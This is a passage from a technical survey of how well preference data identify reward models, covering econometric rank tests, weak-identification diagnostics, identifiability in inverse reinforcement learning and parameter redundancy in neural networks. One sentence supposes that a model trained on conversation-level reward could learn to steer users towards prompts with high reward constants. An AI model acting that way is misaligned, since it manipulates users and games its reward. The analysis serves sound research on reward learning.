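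Rewards that are linear in fixed features don't need this kind of test, because the compared pairs alone determine the rank. Sampling error matters for nonlinear rewards because the sample Jacobian of the score includes the average of $(c-\sigma)\nabla^2\Delta r$, which is zero in the population but not in a sample. In the earlier humour example, where the log odds are $\theta^2$, the true Jacobian is zero if the true $\theta$ is zero. The sample Jacobian at $\theta=0$ is typically about 0.01 after 10,000 comparisons, because it equals twice the gap between the observed share of picks and 50%.

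### Comparing singular values with noise

The Cragg–Donald and Kleibergen–Paap tests both test the null hypothesis that the matrix has rank $r$ against the alternative that its rank is higher. Testing for full rank with $p$ parameters means setting $r=p-1$, so a model passes only if the data provide evidence against a null direction.

Cragg and Donald's test starts with the estimated $m\times p$ Jacobian $\hat G$ and an estimate $\hat\Omega$ of the covariance of its errors, multiplied by $n$. It searches for the rank-$r$ matrix $\Pi$ that is closest to $\hat G$ relative to those errors:

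$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(\Pi)=r}\; n\,\operatorname{vec}(\hat G-\Pi)'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\operatorname{vec}(\hat G-\Pi),$$

where vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one vector. If the true rank is $r$, the minimum has approximately a chi-squared distribution with $(m-r)(p-r)$ degrees of freedom. A larger value than this distribution would plausibly produce is evidence of higher rank. Chen and Fang point out that the search can be slow and that the test requires an invertible covariance matrix.

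Kleibergen and Paap (2003), in *Generalized Reduced Rank Tests using the Singular Value Decomposition*, replace the search with a direct calculation. They rescale $\hat G$ and use its singular value decomposition to separate the $r$ strongest directions from the rest. They then weight the remainder by the inverse of its estimated covariance and compare the result with the same chi-squared distribution. For a square matrix with $r=p-1$, the remainder is a single number, and the statistic is the squared ratio of the smallest singular value to its standard error.

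The coefficient matrix of the toy reward for accuracy and politeness had a smallest singular value of 0.005. If a developer had to estimate the matrix's entries with independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.01, both tests would give a statistic of $(0.005/0.01)^2=0.25$. This is below the 5% cutoff of 3.84, so the developer could not rule out a rank of one. With standard errors of 0.001, the statistic would be about 25, and both tests would reject a rank of one.

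Dividing by the standard error also removes the effect of units. If the developer measures both qualities in tenths of a unit, every entry grows tenfold and the smallest singular value rises from 0.005 to 0.05, but the standard errors also grow tenfold, so the ratio stays the same. The Cragg–Donald distance is unchanged even when only one column changes units. The Kleibergen–Paap test needs its initial rescaling to have this property.

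Kleibergen and Paap applied their test to a published asset-pricing model and could not reject the hypothesis that its parameters were unidentified. The parameters may still be identified, because a noisy estimate of a full-rank Jacobian can give the same result.

Passing a rank test does not prove strong identification either. Suppose a network scores how much each response resembles code in the earlier dataset, which compared poems only with poems and code only with code. Two poems might score 0.01 and 0.02, so compared pairs now differ on this feature, typically by 0.01. After 10,000 comparisons, the mean squared difference is about 0.0001 with a standard error of 0.0000014, and a rank test would strongly reject rank deficiency. Yet if the choices are close to even, the total information about the feature's weight is only 0.25, so the weight has a standard error of 2.

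The rank test compares the Jacobian with its own noise, but the precision of the weight depends on the noise in people's choices. For a reward fitted by its score, the better measure is therefore the rescaled singular value from weak-identification theory, which is divided by the standard deviation of the moments. Both comparisons lead to similar conclusions in the schooling example, which may be why economists often use one statistic for both purposes.

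### When several directions are missing

A reward model can have many null directions, such as one constant for each prompt, so the true rank of its Jacobian may be far below $p-1$. Chen and Fang show that the Kleibergen–Paap test can then reject too rarely or too often. In their example, the true matrix is a 2 × 2 matrix of zeros, and the null hypothesis is that its rank is one. With independent errors of equal size, a nominal 5% test rejects only about 0.35% of the time. The test rejects too often when the errors have correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 that keep the noise matrix away from singularity.

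One remedy is to test for a rank of zero, then one, and so on up to $r$, and reject only if every test rejects. This is valid but loses power. Chen and Fang simulated 6 × 6 matrices, using 10,000 samples of 1,000 observations for each case. When the true rank was five, the procedure rejected 5% of the time, as intended. When the rank was lower, it almost never rejected, and it detected small departures from deficiency well under 5% of the time.

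The paper's own test multiplies $n$ by the sum of the squares of the $p-r$ smallest singular values. To find the cutoff, it first estimates the true rank by counting singular values above a threshold (about 0.18 in these simulations). It then resamples the data to estimate how large the statistic would be if the estimated null directions contained only noise. In the same simulations, the false rejection rate returned to 5% at every rank, and the gain in power grew with the number of missing directions. A second version reserves part of the 5% error allowance for mistakes in the estimated rank.

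For reward models, this correction seems to matter more than the choice between Cragg–Donald and Kleibergen–Paap. However, the threshold applies to raw singular values, so features should be put on comparable scales first. It would also be sensible to remove prompt constants and known redundancies before testing, to avoid using statistical power to rediscover them.

### Testing a nonlinear model

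A nonlinear model's Jacobian depends on its parameters. If identification fails, the estimated parameters may be far from the true ones, so the Jacobian's rank at the estimate may be a poor guide to its rank at the true values. *Detecting Lack of Identification in GMM* (Wright, 2003) extends rank testing to nonlinear models. Its test is a counterpart of the first-stage F-test, which economists use to check whether an instrument such as quarter of birth predicts schooling. The null hypothesis is that the model is underidentified. Antoine and Renault note that the test checks only for a complete lack of identification, so a weakly identified model could pass.

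Wright (2002), in *Testing the Null of Identification in GMM*, reverses the null hypothesis, so that identification is the null. The test divides the volume of a robust confidence set, which remains valid without identification, by the volume of an ordinary one, which does not. As the sample grows, this ratio stays bounded if the model is identified and grows without limit otherwise. The test probably would not detect underidentification that consists of only a few isolated solutions. In the humour example with a 73.1% share of picks, the robust set has two pieces, each about as wide as the ordinary interval, so the ratio would stay close to two however many comparisons the developer collected.

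The reversed null is also risky for an audit because a model passes when the test lacks power. For example, four comparisons between two groups of responses provide little evidence either way about whether the gap is identified, so the model would likely pass.

### Binary choices and the distorted J-test

The econometric simulations closest to preference data concern yes-or-no outcomes. *Weak Identification in Discrete Choice Models* (Frazier, Renault and colleagues, 2021) studies cases in which a possible cause of the outcome is itself affected by hidden factors. One example is whether US food aid affects civil conflict. Countries may receive aid because they are in trouble, so the analysis uses as an instrument the previous year's US wheat production multiplied by each country's usual chance of receiving aid. The outcome follows a probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the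 normal distribution function.

Researchers often check instruments with tests designed for linear models, such as the common rule of thumb that accepts an instrument if its first-stage F-statistic exceeds 10. Frazier and colleagues show that this rule can greatly overstate the information in binary data. In a probit model, each observation's useful variation is the instrument's contribution multiplied by the normal density at that observation. The density is close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain, so extreme values of the instrument contribute almost nothing. In their illustration, the share of an instrument's variance that remains after this weighting falls by 70% as the variance rises from 1 to 5, and by 96% as it rises from 1 to 100.

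This result carries over to Bradley–Terry models, where each comparison has weight $p(1-p)$. Suppose a feature's true coefficient is 1. A pair that differs by 10 units on that feature contributes 100 times as much to the unweighted covariance of feature differences as a pair that differs by 1 unit. But because the first pair's outcome is almost certain, it contributes about 43 times less to the Fisher information. The unweighted matrix has the correct rank but can greatly misstate how strongly the data identify the coefficients.

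Frazier and colleagues' alternative, the distorted J-test, builds on earlier work by Antoine and Renault. The J-statistic is the minimised GMM criterion, scaled so that it should be small if some parameter value satisfies all the moment conditions. The test first estimates the parameters using a version of GMM that recalculates the weights at every candidate value. It then moves the estimate slightly in the direction suspected of being weak and recalculates the criterion, holding the weights fixed. A criterion that barely changes is nearly flat in that direction, so the test rejects weak identification only if the recalculated criterion exceeds a chi-squared cutoff.

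In the four-response example, suppose annotators split evenly between B and C, so the estimated reward gap is zero, and the developer moves it to 1. The criterion rises from zero to 0.85 with four B–C comparisons, which is below the cutoff of 3.84, and to 85 with 400.

The size of the move matters. Frazier and colleagues divide the move by $\log\log n$, which is only 2.2 for 10,000 observations and 2.6 for a million, so the move shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. In their applications, they try 20 moves across the ordinary confidence interval and raise the cutoff to allow for the repeated attempts.

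Their simulations used samples of 500, 5,000 and 10,000, with 1,000 replications of each design. They set the correlation between the instrument and the possible cause to $1.5/n^\lambda$, where $n$ is the sample size. At $\lambda=0.5$ identification is weak, and the correlation is 0.015 in the largest samples. They also varied the spread of the instrument and of the other influences on the cause, and set the correlation between the hidden factors to 0.5 or 0.95.

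In the reported designs with weak identification, the distorted J-test wrongly rejected weakness in 1.0% to 3.1% of samples, below its nominal 5%. Two linear tests did much worse in one design with strongly correlated hidden factors. With 10,000 observations, the F-statistic rule accepted the weak instrument in 13.8% of samples, and a more formal test by Stock and Yogo accepted it in 18.5%. The typical error in the estimated effect was about ten times the effect and did not shrink as the samples grew. A third linear test, designed to be more robust, almost never accepted a weak instrument, but in most designs with strongly correlated hidden factors it was less likely than the distorted J-test to accept an adequate one.

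The power of the distorted J-test rose with sample size and identification strength, and was noticeable even at $\lambda=0.4$ and $0.3$, which are fairly close to the weak case. In some weak designs the estimates had visibly two-peaked distributions, but in others ordinary tests had error rates close to 5%. The rate at which the correlation shrinks therefore does not by itself predict how badly inference will fail.

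The choice of test affected the conclusions from real data. In a study of education and employment among 753 married women, all the tests rejected weak identification, and moving the estimate raised the criterion from 0.12 to as much as 17.4, above the cutoff of 12.0. In the analysis of whether food aid starts civil conflicts, the first-stage F-statistic was 26, well above 10, but the distorted criterion never exceeded 7.5, so that test could not reject weak identification. Because the test is conservative, this result calls for caution about the food-aid estimates but doesn't show that they are uninformative.

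Much of the method does not transfer to reward models. Frazier and colleagues study weak identification that comes from an instrument for an endogenous variable, meaning a possible cause that shares hidden influences with the outcome. A standard reward model has no such instrument, and its weak identification comes from which responses annotators compare. Their setup also has only one weak direction, which is known in advance and determines both where to move the estimate and the correct cutoff. A reward model may have thousands of weak directions, none of them known in advance.

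A reward model fitted by setting its score to zero also has exactly as many moment conditions as parameters. Frazier and colleagues note that the distorted J-test may still work in this case, as it does for the B–C gap. But the ordinary J-test can't detect a wrong choice model here, because the fitted score is zero whether or not annotators follow Bradley–Terry.

### What happens after a pretest

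Frazier and colleagues recommend ordinary inference if their test rejects weak identification and a robust method otherwise. They prove that ordinary inference works in their probit model whenever the estimates are consistent, even if they converge very slowly. This result depends on the probit applying a smooth curve to a linear function, so it may not hold for a neural reward.

The analysis does not cover how the pretest affects later inference, but a simple bound gives some idea of the problem. When identification is weak, the chance that the two-stage procedure rejects a true parameter value is at most the chance of passing the pretest plus the error rate of the robust test. A pretest that rarely passes in such cases therefore limits false rejections. If the robust test has an error rate of 5%, the bound is 8.1% for the distorted J-test at its worst reported pass rate of 3.1%, and 23.5%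 for the Stock–Yogo test at a pass rate of 18.5%.

In *Detecting Identification Failure in Moment Condition Models*, Forneron uses the diagnosis more carefully. The procedure always applies a robust Anderson–Rubin test, and the diagnosis affects only the cutoff, which depends on how many nuisance parameters (those the model needs but that are not of direct interest) are well identified. Forneron proves that, under the paper's assumptions, the whole procedure has an error rate of at most 5% in large samples, even though the cutoff is chosen from the data.

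### The quasi-Jacobian

Forneron's diagnostic replaces the derivative at one estimate with the average slope of the moments across all the parameter values that nearly satisfy them. The steps are:

1. Draw parameter values at random from the region where the weighted size of the sample moments is at most $\kappa_n=\sqrt{2\log\log n/n}$.
2. Fit a linear function $A+B\theta$ to the moments at those draws, choosing $A$ and $B$ to make the largest error as small as possible. The slope matrix $B$ is the quasi-Jacobian.
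3. Calculate a matrix $\Sigma$ that measures the spread of the draws and a matrix $\bar V$ that averages the estimated variance of the moments over them.
4. Find the singular values of $\bar V^{-1/2}B\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$.
5. Count the singular values above $\sqrt{2\log n/n}$. Those below it indicate directions in which identification may be weak.

In the humour example with solutions at 1 and −1, the draws in step 1 fall within about 0.02 of one of the solutions after 10,000 comparisons. As $\theta$ increases, the mismatch between predicted and observed shares falls near 1 and grows near −1. Because the two clusters are mirror images, the best-fitting line through both is flat. The quasi-Jacobian is therefore zero, so it detects the ambiguity that the ordinary Jacobian misses.

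The same argument works for any two solutions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. When the weights are equal, the flat function $A=B=0$ has an error of at most $\kappa_n$ at every draw, so the best linear function must do at least as well. If the moments are zero at both solutions, $A+B\theta_1$ and $A+B\theta_2$ each have length at most $\kappa_n$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\|B(\theta_1-\theta_2)\|\le 2\kappa_n.$$

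As $n$ grows, $\kappa_n$ shrinks to zero, so if there is more than one solution, $B$ becomes singular in the direction that joins them. It also becomes singular if there is one solution but the ordinary Jacobian is singular there. With one solution and a full-rank Jacobian, $B$ converges to the ordinary Jacobian.

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ makes the two cases easier to tell apart. The draws cluster tightly in a well-identified direction, so the multiplication makes its singular value large. They stay spread out in an unidentified direction, so its singular value remains small. The result depends on the parameters' units, although Forneron describes the scaling as independent of them. If a developer expresses a single parameter in units a tenth as large, its values grow tenfold, and both $B$ and $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ shrink tenfold, so the scaled singular value falls by a factor of 100. Parameters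 should therefore be on comparable scales before anyone applies the cutoff.

Forneron first tested the method on a time-series model in which each observation is $\sigma(e_t+\vartheta e_{t-1})$, with independent shocks $e_t$. The moment conditions match the variance and the covariance between neighbouring observations. Both $(\vartheta,\sigma^2)=(0.5,1)$ and $(\vartheta,\sigma^2)=(2,0.25)$ give a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 0.5. In the simulations, the ordinary Jacobian did not reveal this ambiguity even in large samples, but the smallest singular value of the quasi-Jacobian fell below the cutoff.

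The main simulations used an asset-pricing model with two parameters, patience and risk aversion. Forneron ran 2,000 replications of each of three designs. Risk aversion was unidentified in one design and weakly identified in a second, which matched annual US data. Both parameters were well identified in the third. The error rates below are for tests of the true value of the patience parameter at a nominal 5% level, with 1,000 observations.

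| Identification of risk aversion | Flagged as weak, 100 observations | Flagged as weak, 1,000 observations | Error rate of ordinary t-test | Error rate of Forneron's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 22% | 2% |
| Weak | 100% | 98% | 5% | 2% |
| Strong | 14% | 0% | 6% | 5% |

In the unidentified design, the t-test's error rate rose from 2% with 100 observations to 22% with 1,000. The quasi-Jacobian clearly separated the designs. With 1,000 observations, its median smallest singular value was 0.001 without identification, 0.004 with weak identification and 1.8 with strong identification, against a cutoff of 0.12. This is strong evidence that the method works for two parameters, but weaker evidence about borderline cases, because the gaps between the designs were large.

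In a harder test, Forneron fitted a 12-parameter model of consumption, dividends and asset prices to 271 quarters of US data, using 12 moment conditions. Randomly drawn parameter values rarely fell in the narrow region of step 1, so Forneron used an adaptive sampler that gradually concentrated its draws there. Calculating the quasi-Jacobian from 1,000 draws and drawing another 5,000 parameter values from the confidence set took about four hours on a desktop computer.

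The scaled singular values ranged from $2\times10^8$ to below 0.01. Four of the listed values fall below the cutoff of 0.21, although the paper's text reports five weak directions. The ordinary Jacobian was small in three directions and sensitive to the step size used to approximate the derivatives. Changing the random seed of the model's simulations also produced very different parameter estimates with similar fits, as one would expect if several parameters were poorly identified.

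Forneron was mainly interested in two preference parameters. Seven of the other ten appeared well identified, which lowered the cutoff for the robust test from 21 to 11.1. The resulting confidence set for risk aversion ran from 5.41 to 25, the highest value the analysis allowed, so the data provided only a lower limit.

For a reward model, the quasi-Jacobian would be a better check for distant solutions than a rank test at the fitted parameters, if the sampler finds those solutions. If every draw in the humour example came from the cluster around 1, the slope would nearly equal the ordinary derivative and the developer would see no problem. Finding every cluster is difficult even with 12 parameters, and would be harder in a large network.

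The quasi-Jacobian would also flag harmless redundancies, such as the one in the reward $\theta_1\theta_2\phi$. A developer could screen out these false alarms by checking how much the reward contrast of interest varies across the draws. If it varies widely or changes sign, the developer has found specific rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well but rank the responses differently.

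## Rank conditions already used when learning rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations by finding rewards that would make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. As with comparisons, many rewards usually explain the same behaviour. This field is the closest working precedent for a rank diagnostic because its researchers already compute a matrix's rank to decide whether a reward is identified. They have also found cases in which the rank is misleading.

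### Two experts with one reward

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study demonstrators, called experts, who maximise their discounted reward plus $\lambda$ times the randomness (entropy) of their choices. Such an expert picks better actions more often but not always. With two actions, the choice probabilities have the same logistic form as in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a researcher knows the expert's choice probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$. Then the reward must satisfy

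$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v(s)$ is the total the expert can expect from state $s$ onwards. The researcher does not observe $v$, and every choice of $v$ gives a reward that fits. With $|\mathcal S|$ states, one expert therefore leaves $|\mathcal S|$ numbers undetermined. This is the potential-shaping ambiguity again.

A second expert with the same reward but different transition probabilities, or a different discount factor, supplies a second equation for $r(s,a)$. Subtracting one from the other removes the reward. For each action $a$, with $T_a$ as the matrix of transition probabilities,

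$$(I-\gamma_1T_a^1)\,v^1-(I-\gamma_2T_a^2)\,v^2=\lambda\log\pi^2(a\mid\cdot)-\lambda\log\pi^1(a\mid\cdot).$$

Stacking these equations for all actions gives a matrix with $2|\mathcal S|$ columns, one for each unknown entry of $v^1$ and $v^2$. One null direction is always present, because adding $c$ to every reward raises $v^1$ by $c/(1-\gamma_1)$ and $v^2$ by $c/(1-\gamma_2)$ and changes neither expert's behaviour. The highest possible rank is therefore $2|\mathcal S|-1$. At that rank, the equations determine $v^1$ up to a constant, and the formula above then gives the reward up to a constant. At any lower rank, some other change in $v^1$ and $v^2$ alters the reward by more than a constant while both experts remain optimal. Rolland and colleagues thus prove that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when

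$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\\vdots&\vdots\\I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|\mathcal A|}}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|\mathcal A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal S|-1.$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had given an equivalent condition in 2021, but in a form that was hard to check. In econometric terms, the matrix is the Jacobian of the equations with respect to $v^1$ and $v^2$, except for a missing minus sign that does not affect the rank. Because the equations are linear, the Jacobian is the same at every point, so its rank determines global as well as local identification.

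Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems, each with 18 states and five actions, and the condition held in all of them. It also held on a grid of 100 squares, both when the two experts differed only in how often their moves went astray and when they differed only in their discount factors. In both grid experiments, the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

### Deficient rank without bad behaviour

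Demonstrations from any number of experts cannot identify the reward if the state includes something the agent cannot affect, such as the weather. Adding 10 to every reward on rainy days does not change the experts' behavior, because they cannot change how often it rains. Rolland and colleagues prove that each possible value of such a variable has its own constant in the reward that the demonstrations cannot determine.

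These constants don't matter as long as the agent has no influence over the variable, so the paper gives a weaker condition for using a reward in a third environment. Every reward that fits the first two experts leads to optimal behaviour there exactly when watching an expert in that environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. In terms of ranks, adding the third expert must raise the rank by exactly $|\mathcal S|$, which is just enough to determine that expert's own $v$.

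A model of a company's investment decisions met the milder condition but fell far short of the stricter one. The state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and the company cannot influence its productivity. Identification up to a constant would require a rank of 799, but two experts facing slightly different fluctuations in productivity gave a rank of only 552. This left 248 null directions, and the 20 productivity levels account for only 20 of them. The milder condition still held for a third environment with far larger fluctuations, and the recovered reward correctly predicted the company's behaviour there. A diagnostic that reported only the rank would have wrongly suggested that the data were insufficient for this prediction.

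Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features can also remove the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues add a column to the matrix for each feature weight, and rows that require any change in the reward to be a combination of the features. With three features in the investment model (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the enlarged matrix had full column rank, 803, so the reward was identified exactly, with no free constant. As with coarse features in comparison data, the full rank came from the restriction, not from more informative behaviour. The restriction was correct in this simulation because the true reward was built from those three features.

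### Estimated transition probabilities

Researchers often have to estimate transition probabilities from data, and the errors can hide a deficient rank, as with any estimated Jacobian. Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the rank with a threshold. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, measured by the largest singular value of the difference. If $\hat\sigma$ is the second-smallest singular value of the estimated stacked matrix, the true matrix satisfies the rank condition whenever

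$$\hat\sigma>\epsilon\sqrt{2|\mathcal A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

The test ignores the smallest singular value because it corresponds to the constant that is always free. With four actions, discount factors of 0.9 and $\epsilon=0.01$, the threshold is about 0.025, and a value below it is inconclusive.

For 100 states and four actions, the paper's worst-case bound requires about 450 million sampled transitions per action to guarantee $\epsilon=0.01$ with 95% confidence. Errors in practice are probably much smaller than this bound implies.

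Like the rank tests of econometrics, this rule compares a singular value with the noise in the matrix, and it has the same gap. If the transition probabilities are known exactly, $\epsilon$ is zero and any positive singular value passes, no matter how little the experts' behaviour reveals about the reward.

### The reversed reward

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses this gap to construct a counterexample with two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and $\lambda=1$. In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, the probability of moving to state 0 is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to $0.25+\beta$.

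The first expert has no influence and chooses at random, so it would behave the same if the reward were reversed, with −1 in state 1. The second expert has a little influence and slightly avoids action 0 in state 0, while an agent with the reversed reward would slightly favour it. The rank condition here is a rank of three, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it holds for every $\beta>0$. The table shows how much data it would take for the difference to reach two standard errors.

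| $\beta$ | Rank | Action 0 in state 0, true reward | Action 0 in state 0, reversed reward | Visits to state 0 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 0.01 | 3 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 49,000 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 450 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 36% | 65% | 12 |

At $\beta=0.01$, the first expert's behaviour is optimal for the reversed reward, and the second expert's falls short of the optimum by only about 0.0001 in total discounted value. A researcher with a few thousand observations could easily infer the reversed reward.

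Now suppose a new agent trains on that reward in an environment where state 1 is permanent and action 0 keeps the agent in state 0. It stays in state 0 about 96% of the time at each step, when it should leave as soon as possible. Measured by the true reward, including the entropy bonus, it achieves about 11.4 instead of 16.2, which is the loss of 4.81 that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (The formula printed in the paper describes a slightly different environment, in which the loss would be about 1.13.)

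This is weak identification. The reward is identified for every positive $\beta$, but the number of visits needed grows in proportion to $1/\beta^2$. If $\beta$ shrank like $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of visits $n$ grew, the true and reversed rewards would never become easy to tell apart, as in Stock and Wright's thought experiment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reached this conclusion through the geometry of rewards and do not cite the econometric work, which makes the agreement between the two more persuasive.

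### Principal angles

One expert's demonstrations cannot detect reward changes of the form $v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$, which form a linear subspace. With two experts, the only undetected changes are those in both subspaces, and the rank condition requires these to be constants. The condition does not account for changes that lie in one subspace and almost in the other.

Principal angles measure how close two subspaces come to sharing directions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the pair that gave the first, and so on. For two experts, the first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second is zero exactly when the rank condition fails.

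In the counterexample, the first expert's behaviour is unaffected by any change to the reward of state 1. The second expert's behaviour is unaffected by the same change if the reward for action 0 in state 0 also changes by $0.9\beta$ times that amount. After removing constants, the angle between these two reward changes is about 0.4 degrees at $\beta=0.01$, 4 degrees at $\beta=0.1$ and 22 degrees at $\beta=0.5$.

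The angle can be small even when transition probabilities differ greatly. At $\beta=0$, state 0 is three times as likely in one environment as in the other, but the angle is zero because neither expert's actions have any effect.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn the second angle, $\theta_2$, into a guarantee. If each expert's behaviour is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the recovered reward, then an agent trained on that reward in any environment loses at most

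$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma_{\mathcal R}\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal R}$ are constants that depend on the problem. The theorem assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.

Geometrically, the proof uses near-optimality for each expert to confine the recovered reward to a narrow strip around the rewards that fit that expert exactly. If two strips cross at a wide angle, they overlap in a small diamond around the true reward. If they are almost parallel, the overlap is long and thin, and the recovered reward can be far from the true one without leaving either strip. Other things being equal, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 in the counterexample tightens the bound by a factor of about 3,700.

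The bound explains the failure but is far too loose to serve as a cutoff. Under the usual entropy bonus, it contains the factor $\exp\!\big(2R/((1-\gamma)\lambda)\big)$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, that factor alone is about 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that these worst-case constants tend to be large.

Their experiments better support using the angle as a relative measure. Two experts crossed a grid where wind sometimes pushed one north and the other east. Stronger wind increased the second principal angle. With between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert, larger angles went with more accurate rewards and smaller losses in two new environments.

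If the largest principal angle between an old environment and a new one is small, even a reward learned from a single expert can be used in the new one with limited loss. A developer therefore wants training environments that differ widely from one another, but a target environment that resembles at least one of them.

### The Hessian and its kernel

Angles describe what each environment could reveal but not how much a given set of demonstrations has revealed. For that, one can use the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it for rewards that are linear in known features, $r_\theta=\theta^\top\phi$. In any direction $\xi$,

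$$\xi^\top H(\theta)\,\xi=\frac1\lambda\,E\big[Z_\xi^2\big],\qquad Z_\xi=\sum_t\big[Q_\xi(s_t,a_t)-V_\xi(s_t)\big].$$

Here $V_\xi$ is the expected future total of the reward $\xi^\top\phi$ before the agent picks its action, and $Q_\xi$ is the expected total after it picks, both under the optimal policy for $\theta$. The sum $Z_\xi$ measures how much the chosen actions affect this total. If they never affect it, the Hessian is zero in direction $\xi$.

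The Hessian's kernel is the set of directions in which it is zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two parameter values lead to the same optimal behaviour exactly when their difference lies in the kernel, and that the kernel is the same at every $\theta$. The irregular points that complicate Rothenberg's theorem therefore cannot occur here. A researcher could find the correct kernel even from a badly wrong estimate of $\theta$, although the nonzero eigenvalues would change.

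Those other eigenvalues determine how precise the estimate is. The paper proves that the squared estimation error, weighted by the Hessian, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ demonstrations. As with the weighted errors for comparison graphs, this weighted error can be small even when the error in a direction with a small eigenvalue is large.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Hessian to choose the environment for each new demonstration. Their method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the environment whose Hessian is largest relative to the information already collected, which favors environments that test directions earlier demonstrations barely tested. The paper uses principal angles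 only to measure how varied each set of training environments is.

In one experiment, the method chose among ten environments with 20 states each. When all ten revealed the same things about the reward, choosing carefully made no difference. In the most uneven sets of environments, the worst loss across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations was 0.136 for the full method and 0.196 for taking the environments in turn. Skipping the initial cycle lowered this loss to 0.126, although the theory does not cover that version. With 100 random mazes, that version needed only 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking the mazes in turn for 100 demonstrations.

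It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which is still informative because it shows that all the squares the expert can reach are equally rewarding.

Villin and colleagues also bound the loss in environments outside the training set. One part of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other part depends on how much the new environment relies on directions that no training environment tests, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

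### From demonstrations to comparisons

A comparison can test a reward difference directly, without relying on behavior in the environment. In the counterexample, one visit to state 0 at $\beta=0.01$ carries Fisher information of about 0.00002 on the reward of state 1. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and directly compare state 1 with state 0, one comparison carries about 0.2, roughly 10,000 times as much. Four such comparisons would separate the true reward from the reversed one about as well as 49,000 visits. This calculation, like the others below, combines formulas from the two fields and is not a published result about preference data.

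The advantage depends on what annotators judge by. If they use regret, potential shaping does not affect their choices. In the first expert's environment, no action is better than any other, so these annotators would be indifferent between all of them. Their comparisons would have the same null directions as the expert's behaviour.

With preference data, a second kind of pair plays the role of a second environment. In the toy reward for accuracy and politeness, pairs that differ by one unit of each leave the direction $(1,-1)$ untested, and pairs that differ by 1 unit of accuracy and 1.01 units of politeness leave $(1.01,-1)$ untested. The angle between these directions is about 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees), which is also the smallest singular value of the coefficient matrix. An auditor could use principal angles to check whether a proposed batch of comparisons would test anything new. These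 angles don't depend on the number of comparisons or the noise in them, so the auditor would still need the information matrix to judge precision.

The free constant for each prompt is like the one for the weather, because a response cannot change its own prompt. But in a long conversation, each reply influences what the user writes next, so a model trained to maximise its total reward over the conversation could learn to steer users towards prompts whose constants happen to be high.

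For a language model, demonstrations and comparisons can have the same null directions. Adding a given word to a text always produces the same result, and Villin and colleagues show that with such deterministic transitions and a fixed starting point, the Hessian is proportional to the covariance of the features across the expert's trajectories. Comparing pairs of responses drawn independently from the same expert would give information about exactly the same directions. With $\lambda=1$, each comparison would carry at most half as much information as a demonstration. But these results assume that people write each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is much harder to believe than that they can usually pick the better of two.

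With comparisons, the auditor also doesn't need to estimate transition probabilities, provided the reward model scores whole responses. For neural networks, Villin and colleagues suggest computing the Hessian for the final layer only, as Shen and colleagues did with the information matrix. This would keep the calculation manageable, but it could not detect ambiguity in the features that the earlier layers compute.

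## Where the diagnostic fails for neural networks, and what can replace it

Restricting the check to the final layer is a compromise. When developers train the whole network, the Jacobian has a column for every parameter. It is rank-deficient whatever the annotators compared, and much of that deficiency is unrelated to human preferences.

### Redundant parameters

Many theorems about neural networks concern rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a bias, $w^\top x+b$, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The next layer multiplies this output by a weight $v$, so the unit contributes $v\max(0,w^\top x+b)$. Doubling $w$ and $b$ while halving $v$ leaves this contribution unchanged, just as doubling $\theta_1$ and halving $\theta_2$ leaves the earlier reward $\theta_1\theta_2\phi$ unchanged. A small rescaling of this kind moves the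 parameters, to first order, in the direction $(w,b,-v)$, which is therefore a null direction for any data.

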